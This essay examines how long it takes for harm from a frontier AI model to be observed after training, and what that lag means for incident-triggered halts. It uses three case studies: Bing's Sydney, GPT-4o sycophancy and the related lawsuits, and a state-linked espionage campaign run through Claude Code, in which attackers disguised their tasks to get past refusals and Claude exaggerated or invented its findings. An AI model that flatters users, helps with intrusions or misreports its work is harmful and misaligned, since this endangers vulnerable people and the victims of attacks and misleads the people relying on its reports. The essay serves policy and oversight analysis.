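# The time lag between training a frontier AI model and observing its harm, and what it means for incident-triggered halts

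## Why observed harm can come from an older model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). Developers usually release a model to the public months after training it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney in AI Frontiers, describes this as normal for ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, with staff spending months testing and refining each model inside the company before release.

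Some proposals would halt frontier development after a serious incident. An incident here is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm outside the developer's intended use or test. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. A halt's trigger is the condition, set in advance, that starts it. A harm-based halt begins only after somebody has observed harm, and it may cover training, use or release.

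Nuclear power is a partial precedent. According to AI Frontiers, US regulation became so strict after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 that construction of new plants stalled until 2013. But reactors stay in service for decades, so a halt after an accident still reaches most of the reactors that share the fault. AI developers replace their best models much faster, so the model at fault may no longer be the strongest one by the time anyone orders a halt.

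### The objection

Put as numbered premises with a conclusion, the objection runs as follows:

1. Serious harm from a frontier model tends to appear only after wide use, which begins months after training ends.
2. People then need more time to recognise the harm, trace it to the model and tell whoever can order a halt.
3. By that point the developer already has a successor: a more capable model that is in training, fully trained or in internal use.
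4. A halt tied to the incident therefore comes too late for the successor.

The argument combines two separate claims, that there is a lag and that a successor exists, and either can be true while the other is false. A developer might take a year to learn of a harm but train nothing stronger in the meantime, in which case a halt would still be timely. Or the harm might be discovered on the day of release, when the company's next model is already three-quarters of the way through training. Faster detection would not help then, because the company began training the successor before the older model had any customers. Judging whether a halt would be timely therefore requires knowing what else the company was training or using on the day of the decision, not just how long the lag was.

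A halt that comes too late to prevent a model from existing can still be in time to stop its release, use or further training, but the order would have to cover what the company does internally as well as what it sells. How much the delay matters depends on the successor gap, which is the difference in capability between the model that caused the incident and the most capable model in existence on the day of the decision. A late halt loses little if the gap is small, but if it is large, the halt may remove a weaker product from the market and leave a much stronger model in use inside the company.

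### From pretraining to a decision

A model's training begins with pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes this stage as training on a large body of internet text to predict the next word. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning as well, so capability can keep rising during this stage.

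Next, staff and outside experts test the model for failures and dangerous abilities. Internal deployment may begin at the same time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. For a halt, the relevant part is use for real work, beyond testing. Release is the date when people outside the company can first use the model, whether all customers or a selected group. Wide use follows, and an incident may eventually occur. Somebody then has to detect the incident, disclose it and decide what to do.

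Three lags need exact definitions:

- **Detection lag** is the time from the harmful event until someone able to act recognises it and its cause.
- **Disclosure lag** is the time from detection until a regulator, the victim or the public learns of the incident. These audiences may learn of it on different dates, so any figure has to name the audience.
- **Total lag** is the time from the end of a model's training to the decision to halt because of its harm.

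For a released model the total lag is a sum:

total lag = (training to release) + (release to incident) + detection lag + disclosure lag + (time to decide)

If the developer orders the halt, it does not have to wait for disclosure to anyone else. If the harm occurs before release, the time from training to the incident replaces the two terms that involve release.

Whether the halt can stop the successor's training depends on how this total compares with the developer's schedule. Let *T* be the total lag, and let *s* and *c* be the times from the end of the older model's training to the start and end of the successor's. If *T* is less than *s*, the halt can prevent the successor's training from starting. If *T* falls between *s* and *c*, the halt interrupts the training partway. If *T* exceeds *c*, the successor is already trained, and the halt can only restrict what the developer does with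 it. Suppose a developer starts its next training run six months after finishing the last one, and the run takes four months. A halt after a total lag of eight months would come halfway through the run, and a halt after eleven months would come a month after it ended.

### Why rare failures wait for wide use

A failure that occurs once in millions of sessions generally appears only after millions of sessions, and a model that only its developer's staff can use may never have that many.

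Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails dangerously in one session out of 10 million, at random. If the public runs a million sessions a day, the expected wait for the first failure is 10 days. If the company's staff run 10,000 sessions a day, the expected wait is 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

These waits are averages. With a failure rate *p* per session, the probability of at least one failure in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After 10 million sessions that probability is about 63 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure takes about 30 million sessions, which is a month of public use or more than eight years of internal use. Six months of internal use would give 1.8 million sessions and a chance of about 16 per cent. A careful developer could therefore use the model for half a year, see nothing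 wrong and release it, and the failure would probably appear in public use within two weeks.

The weak point is the assumption that a model fails at the same rate inside the company as outside. Stix and colleagues point out that a developer can use a model internally before adding the safeguards that customers get. Some internal versions comply with every request, including harmful ones. Internal models may also have permission to read and change company code or use large amounts of computing power. Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative because companies publish so little about internal use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) state more firmly that internal systems often run with reduced safeguards, and that companies can let them write experimental code and launch training runs.

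If such conditions raised the failure rate a hundredfold, to one session in 100,000, the expected wait at 10,000 sessions a day would also fall to 10 days. Each failure could also do more damage, since a customer's chatbot normally cannot alter the developer's own servers. Counting sessions is a crude measure because a request for a recipe and a night of unsupervised work on a company's code each count as one session.

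Other harms depend on who the users are. A company's staff will include few fraudsters and few people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis, so the company may not learn how the model behaves with them, even from a very large number of internal sessions. This makes the argument from exposure fairly strong for misuse by customers and for harm to vulnerable users. The argument is much weaker for a model that acts on its own with wide permissions, because it could do serious harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

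### GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot

GPT-4 is a useful first case because most of the dates are public. OpenAI says the model finished training in August 2022. That month it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe the model for weaknesses. Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, also had early access. According to Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft then built it into its search engine, Bing.

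Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited set of users. Its replies soon alarmed some of them. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, was "deeply unsettled" by a long conversation with it, Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. The chatbot had called itself Sydney and said it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge*). OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the limits to 17 February.

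It is debatable whether this was an incident, since the reported harm was fright and insult and nobody ordered a halt. The table uses Microsoft's limits as an end point because they are the closest thing to a decision. The ranges arise because OpenAI gave only the month in which training ended.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| End of GPT-4's training (August 2022) to the Bing preview (7 February 2023) | 160–190 days |
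| Bing preview to Microsoft's limits (17 February) | 10 days |
| Microsoft's limits to its confirmation that Bing ran on GPT-4 (mid-March) | about 4 weeks |
| End of training to Sam Altman's statement that GPT-5 was not in training (13 April) | 225–255 days |

About 95 per cent of the time between the end of training and the limits passed before the preview began. Journalists and researchers found and published the chatbot's faults within days of gaining access to it. If this case is typical, faster incident reporting would shorten the total lag very little, because companies spend most of it testing and building a product.

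Microsoft's own explanation supports the claim that harm appears only once people use a model. *Building the New Bing*, by the Microsoft executive Jordi Ribas, reports that his team learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the laboratory. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had an interest in believing this, since it had missed the fault, and its own figures cast doubt on the explanation. The company blamed very long conversations, but these were not extremely rare, as about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Testers who had deliberately kept talking would have had a fair chance of seeing the same behaviour.

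Some users apparently did see it. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled the later ones. Matsakis (2023) reported the same complaint in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. A researcher who found the post said the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed to have no idea what was going on.

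How this changes the chronology depends on which model Gupta was using. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old name for a feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. But Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a later investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft at first denied having used GPT-4 in the Indian tests and then confirmed it. This report is second-hand and does not establish that Gupta's exchange involved GPT-4. If it did, the first known complaint preceded Microsoft's limits by 86 days, and the detection lag was nearly three months rather than the few days it appears to be. The information was on Microsoft's own website throughout, but nobody both understood the complaint and could act on it. GPT-4's release would also move back to 2022, since a selected group outside the two companies was already using it.

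The Bing case runs against the objection in one respect, because the disturbing replies came from the newest model. Press reports in February 2023 described the chatbot as powered by ChatGPT, whose underlying model was GPT-3.5. Ribas then wrote that the new model was much more powerful than that. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March, Fortune (2023) reported Microsoft's confirmation that Bing had been running on it for five weeks. At the time of the replies, most people outside the two companies thought an older model was the state of the art, so a regulator acting on public information that February could easily have named the wrong model.

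The lag also depends on which date counts as the end of training. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI staff described about six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use, and the company was still testing the launch version on 10 March 2023, a month after Bing's preview had opened. The lag would disappear if it were measured from the last adjustment. But August 2022 is the better starting point for judging a halt, because the model already had its broad abilities by then, and Microsoft had found it powerful enough to build a product around. The choice of date is harder for later models, which had much heavier reinforcement learning.

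Within a month of GPT-4's announcement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter whose supporters included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The letter asked laboratories to pause the training of more advanced systems for at least six months, as Digital Trends reported. The pause would have applied to any system "more powerful than GPT-4", according to the report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*. The letter was prompted by concern about the safety of future systems rather than by observed harm, but its date is a realistic one on which somebody might have decided on a harm-based halt.

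Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter by video link at an MIT event on 13 April 2023. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman said, according to Gizmodo. If that was accurate, a pause ordered that day would have come seven to eight months after GPT-4 finished training, but before OpenAI had started training its next generation.

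The word "apparently" is necessary because The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4, which raised safety issues that the letter had left out. An improved GPT-4 would count as a successor if it was more capable, whatever its name. Altman was also speaking only for OpenAI, and he had an interest in making the letter look misinformed. Even so, his statement shows that a lag of half a year or more does not guarantee a successor, since that depends on how closely a company spaces its training runs.

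### Why the strongest models are the hardest to see

Apollo Research's 2025 report gives reasons to expect that, when an older model causes harm, a successor will more often already exist out of public view. In it, Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where they are the "least transparent" to outside researchers. A company whose model can do the work of its own AI researchers has a motive to use the model internally rather than sell it, since selling it would give competitors the same advantage. Some models might then never be released, in which case they could not set off a halt that depends on harm to customers.

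Their evidence was thin, as they acknowledged. They noted that GPT-4 was available internally for six months, that OpenAI's Voice Engine became publicly available more than a year after it was completed, and that an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. These examples show that companies sometimes hold finished models for long periods, but not that the periods were growing. That part of the argument rests on incentives.

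Kwon and Casper explain why the difference in visibility matters for oversight. When a company sells access to a model, outsiders learn about it through user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use, they write, generates no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Their claim is too strong for cases where an internal model damages another organisation's systems, because the victim may well notice. Kwon and Casper accept that incident reports can reveal failures, but they object that regulators would still know nothing of the operations that led up to the accident.

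They also describe internal systems as changing continuously, through repeated fine-tuning, new connections to other software and separate variants for separate tasks. A halt order that names a model by its public version might not describe anything the company is running. A regulator who wanted to know whether a successor existed would have to ask the developer. Everyone outside OpenAI was in that position in April 2023, when the public evidence on GPT-5 consisted of Altman's answer to an interviewer.

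## GPT-4o and harm to users' mental health, 2024–2026

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son for months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, about fifteen months before the family sued. OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5, earlier in August. During those fifteen months, OpenAI also found a different fault in GPT-4o and began to reverse it within four days.

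### The April 2025 update

OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

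Before launching the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, tried it on a small number of users and asked experienced staff to talk to it. The model did well on the questions, and the users liked it. Some of the staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable. The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval, and a model trained to win approval was likely to do well.

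Once the update was public, the flattery was easy to detect because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could notice the difference, whether or not they were in distress. Their feedback went directly to OpenAI, which still had the old version and could reverse the update without proving that anyone had been hurt.

OpenAI reversed the update by returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which also had problems. The faulty update was in general use for only about four days, so it cannot explain months of conversations like those Raine's parents describe. In early August 2025, shortly before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

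### Why the wider pattern took more than a year

Journalists documented cases before Raine's parents sued. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times wrote about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", and her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy in July 2025. Reporters could show that such cases existed but could not tell how common they were.

The families had chat logs, which outsiders rarely see. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, Raine's parents used them to support their claim that ChatGPT had validated their son's "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm to Raine's misuse of the product. By mid-November 2025, plaintiffs were asking California's courts to handle eight such lawsuits together. Five of the eight allege wrongful death, and The Volokh Conspiracy's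 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16 to 48.

One of the five cases is about Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His parents sued on 6 November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If a person's condition changes after the model changes, that is some evidence about the cause, but other things in the person's life can change over the same months. A court has to separate these possible causes for each person individually.

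Only OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which it published on 27 October, estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups may overlap. OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users that August. At that number, the estimates amount to about 490,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and just over a million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimates cover people in apparent crisis who used ChatGPT, many of whom would have been in crisis without it.

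Conversations this rare are hard to count, and OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease. As a hypothetical example, suppose software correctly labels 99 per cent of users who show signs of suicidal planning and 99 per cent of those who do not. Out of a million users, 1,500 would show such signs at OpenAI's estimated rate. The software would flag 1,485 of them along with 9,985 other people, so about seven in eight of its warnings would be false. OpenAI points out that small changes in the method can change the estimate substantially.

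The fault is also hard to reproduce in a short test. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later, which a tester who asked only one question would not see.

Even a perfect count would not establish the cause, which would require a comparison, for instance between similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or between users of different models. OpenAI's October figures cover how many users seemed to be in crisis and how well the model answered them, but not what happened to them afterwards. By the end of 2025, it was clear that many people in crisis were talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's own statements showed that GPT-4o had sometimes handled such conversations badly. Whether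 it caused any particular death is still disputed.

### The lawsuits in 2026

On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together (*Order Re*, 2026). The judge paused all twelve until a trial judge was appointed. OpenAI had supported the arrangement, while Adam Raine's father had opposed it.

The plaintiffs who asked for it argued that their cases involved the same product "and even version". *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, a firm that represents some of them, describes the lawsuits as arising from GPT-4o. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with further training, so the name covers at least six versions. This makes it harder to tell which version a given user was talking to and how long the total lag was. For a halt ordered in late August 2025, the lag would be more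 than fifteen months if counted from the end of training for the original release, but it could be as little as four months if counted from the latest update.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect young users. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, which draws on an Associated Press report. The states' allegations may concern events before then. If so, their case also lags behind the events, and OpenAI can reply that it has already changed the product.

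One of the states' demands would restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This demand, made 29 months after GPT-4o's release, resembles a harm-based halt aimed at successor models. The states also complain of AI agents that hacked into other companies, so the demand does not rest only on harm to ChatGPT's users.

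No court had upheld the allegations when the states sued, fourteen months after the Raines did. A trigger that required a court to find that GPT-4o had caused a death would therefore still not have been met. A trigger that required only the filing of a lawsuit could have started a halt in August 2025, but only after GPT-5 was released. OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion came just early enough to trigger a halt before that release.

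### What a halt in August 2025 would have stopped

A freeze on new releases at the start of August would have kept GPT-5 from the public and left GPT-4o in place for everyone. A freeze after the Raines sued would have come too late to block GPT-5 and would still have left GPT-4o available to some users. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). An order to stop using GPT-4o would have reversed that decision, which a freeze on new releases would not have done.

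OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after GPT-5's release (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, though they may have included some of the people most attached to the model. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers kept access for longer.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o was retired, after stopping her seizure medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for coming off it and urged her not to tell her doctors. They sued on 27 October 2026, more than eight months after her death, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and replied that Wan had used an older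 model and that newer ones do better. The claim is unproven and concerns medical advice rather than mental health. If it is correct, an order to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025 could have prevented the harm, but a freeze on new releases could not have.

All of this matters more if GPT-5 was safer for people in distress. OpenAI's first evidence that it was safer concerned sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the version of GPT-5 that answers most questions, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to get good scores as well as to be more candid. The company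 did not yet have a benchmark for emotional dependency or distress, which were much closer to the subject of the lawsuits.

On 26 August OpenAI added that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but it did not explain how it measured this. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, and better evidence came later that month. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, although they belonged to a network it had built.

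OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) then compared the updated model with the 15 August version of GPT-5 on new tests, measuring the share of answers that did not break the company's rules.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | no figure |
| Poor responses in mental health emergencies | baseline | over 25% fewer | no figure |
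| Undesired answers on mental health, rated by clinicians | baseline | no figure | 39% fewer |
| Undesired answers on self-harm and suicide, rated by clinicians | baseline | no figure | 52% fewer |
| Acceptable answers, mental health test | no figure | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable answers, emotional reliance test | no figure | 50.7% | 97.6% |

OpenAI built the last two tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the low August scores do not describe ordinary use. They do suggest that most of the improvement on delusions, psychosis and mania came with the October update rather than with GPT-5's release. GPT-4o has no score on these tests, so the claim that the August model handled such conversations better than GPT-4o depends mainly on the unexplained 25 per cent figure.

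Outside OpenAI, the blogger thezvi was less positive. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he found the fast version of GPT-5 not much better than GPT-4o except for its personality and its lower sycophancy, which "still isn't great". This is one experienced user's impression and weak evidence about people in crisis, but he agrees with OpenAI that sycophancy fell.

A freeze in late August would probably have done the most damage if it had covered updates as well as new models. OpenAI was already preparing a change to GPT-5 that would calm users and bring them back to reality, and a strict freeze would have kept the August version in service. It might also have stopped a safeguard for people who still used GPT-4o. In September OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model mid-conversation, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT reproduced in Willison (2025).

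Complaints continued after OpenAI released GPT-5 and its successors. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, allege that ChatGPT failed to alert anyone after he asked it on 30 March about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT more than six weeks before that conversation. In May 2026 OpenAI still called it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risks that become clear only over time.

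GPT-5 was also more capable than GPT-4o in ways unrelated to this fault. OpenAI treated its reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution in case it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025, a regulator had reason to want GPT-5 released for the sake of users' mental health, but also had reason to hold it back because of the risk of biological weapons.

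## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code, 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The attacks it could confirm had begun less than two weeks earlier, whereas the harm to ChatGPT's users took far longer to establish. An attack run through a developer's servers leaves records there, and the developer can stop it by closing the attacker's accounts.

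Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They worked through Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the attackers disguised what they were doing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that they targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

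Anthropic does not give the exact day of detection. The table counts from 15 September, so its figures could be off by several days.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after detection |
|---|---|---|
| First half of September | First confirmed attacks | up to 14 before |
| About 15 September | Anthropic detects the campaign | 0 |
| About 25 September | Ten-day investigation ends | 10 |
| 29 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
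| 15 October | Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its report | 59 |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 |
| 26 November | A House committee asks Anthropic to testify | 72 |
| 17 December | Hearing in Congress | 93 |

### The models on sale and the model on its way

Anthropic's report does not name the version of Claude the attackers used. The newest at the time was Opus 4.1, released on 5 August, four to six weeks before the attackers began. They could also have used Sonnet 4 or Opus 4, both released on 22 May, 14 to 17 weeks before, or one of the older models still available. A regulator relying on the report could not have known which model to name in a halt order.

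Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which it presented as its best model for coding, two weeks after detecting the campaign. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic had tested the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses before the release, partly with Carnegie Mellon University. Such tests take time, so Anthropic had almost certainly finished most of the model's training before it detected the campaign. Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5 and may well have been in training when the campaign was detected.

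The objection to harm-based halts therefore holds here for training, since even an order on the day of detection would have come too late to prevent Sonnet 4.5 from being trained. But a freeze on releases ordered when the ten-day investigation ended would have come about four days before Sonnet 4.5's release and kept it from customers. By the time the public heard of the campaign, customers had been using the model for more than six weeks.

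Anthropic's shorter post of the same title reports that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in the company's tests. At that rate, they would grow by about a quarter in the 59 days between detection and publication. This estimate is rough because it uses a trend across many models and does not measure the gap between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

### Who controlled each part of the lag

The time to detection depended on both Anthropic and the attackers, unlike the models' release dates, which Anthropic chose, and the start of the campaign, which the attackers chose. At the December hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Representative Seth Magaziner asked why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to detect the campaign. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, replied that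 the attackers had hidden their location and what they were doing. An automated system eventually raised an alert, and people then took over.

The two-week detection lag is approximate. Graham counted from the first *confirmed* attack, and there may have been earlier ones, but the first successful intrusion may have come some days after the first attempt. Anthropic then took ten days to establish how serious the campaign was. Including those days, the lag was at most about 24 days from the first confirmed attack.

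After detecting the campaign, Anthropic almost entirely controlled when others found out. During its ten-day investigation it notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities, so they probably learned of the campaign within ten days of its detection. The public learned of it after about two months. Anthropic's report doesn't explain why it was published seven weeks after the investigation ended. Anthropic may have needed the time to protect victims or help the authorities, and a legal deadline might have shortened the delay.

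Before November, Anthropic had said in a post on cyber defence that it countered espionage by an actor resembling a Chinese state group. This was probably a separate operation, because it targeted telecommunications, which are not among GTG-1002's listed targets.

Congress responded fairly quickly after the report was published. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) came 13 days later, and the hearing took place three weeks after that. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 two days before the request. A legislature that learns of an incident from the developer's report may therefore not hold a hearing until the developer has released three more models.

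A government agency could have acted sooner. Graham told the committee that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. Part of the government may therefore have known about Sonnet 4.5 while another part was learning about the attacks. A halt in late September would have required someone to combine the two pieces of information.

### Evidence that outsiders could not check

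Within a day of publication, security specialists complained that Anthropic had given them nothing to verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, noted that there were no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that others can look for on their own systems. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that he also said the methods were off-the-shelf and existing defences could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

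Other companies had published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that the security firm Volexity had released indicators in October with its own report on a suspected China-linked group that used AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released open models, so he too had an interest in the matter, but Beaumont's and Easterly's complaints do not depend on anyone's motives.

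Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham later testified under oath that the recipients included other frontier laboratories. The Strategist had also found that the report gave no grounds for blaming China, and both men offered some. They cited the attackers' infrastructure, their choice of targets, and the fact that they kept Chinese office hours and holidays.

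Sharing the indicators privately is a real check, because a rival laboratory could say if they turned up nothing. But neither Klein nor Graham named anyone who had confirmed the findings, and a regulator could hardly base a halt on evidence it had not seen.

Even the basic facts varied between accounts. Anthropic's post first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and the next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that at least 30 organisations had been breached, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Magaziner called the campaign an attack on US organisations, while Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, without saying whether any were American. An official applying a trigger based on the number of victims,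 or on harm inside the United States, could have reached a different conclusion depending on which account they read.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent covers the work done during the attacks and leaves out the software that the attackers built to direct Claude. Klein called building that software the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so its operators had to check the results. Klein still thought that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. It seems fair to conclude that Claude greatly increased what a few skilled people could do. But if a halt were triggered when an AI system carried out most of an attack, the outcome in this case would depend on whether the preparation counted.

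Only Anthropic had the full records, and relying on the developer's account would be a bigger problem if an incident could trigger a halt. Anthropic published its account when the likely consequence was embarrassment. A developer that expected to lose its newest product would have a reason to delay publishing or to describe the incident in milder terms. An outside body would need access to the developer's logs and to the victims before it could decide whether the incident met the trigger for a halt.

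### The response, and later models

Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it found them. It also improved its classifiers, the software that flags suspicious use, and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks early. Its report doesn't mention withdrawing a model or delaying a release.

Anthropic asks in the report why a company should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse in this way. It answers that defenders need the same abilities, and notes that its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the attacks. This is a good reason to get new models to defenders, but a weaker reason to sell them to everyone at the same time.

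Graham also argued that because the attackers used an American company's model, Anthropic could see them, stop them and warn the government. If a halt had taken Claude off the market, they might have switched to a model that nobody was monitoring. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that they had not already switched and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham thought they used Claude because it was probably better at coding and at working independently. If he is right, losing access to it would have hindered the attackers, at least until other models caught up, which he expected many to do soon.

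Some members of Congress were far from calling for a halt. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that oversight was "not about slowing innovation". Morgan Luttrell told the witnesses that "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going". Magaziner did want to hold back sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

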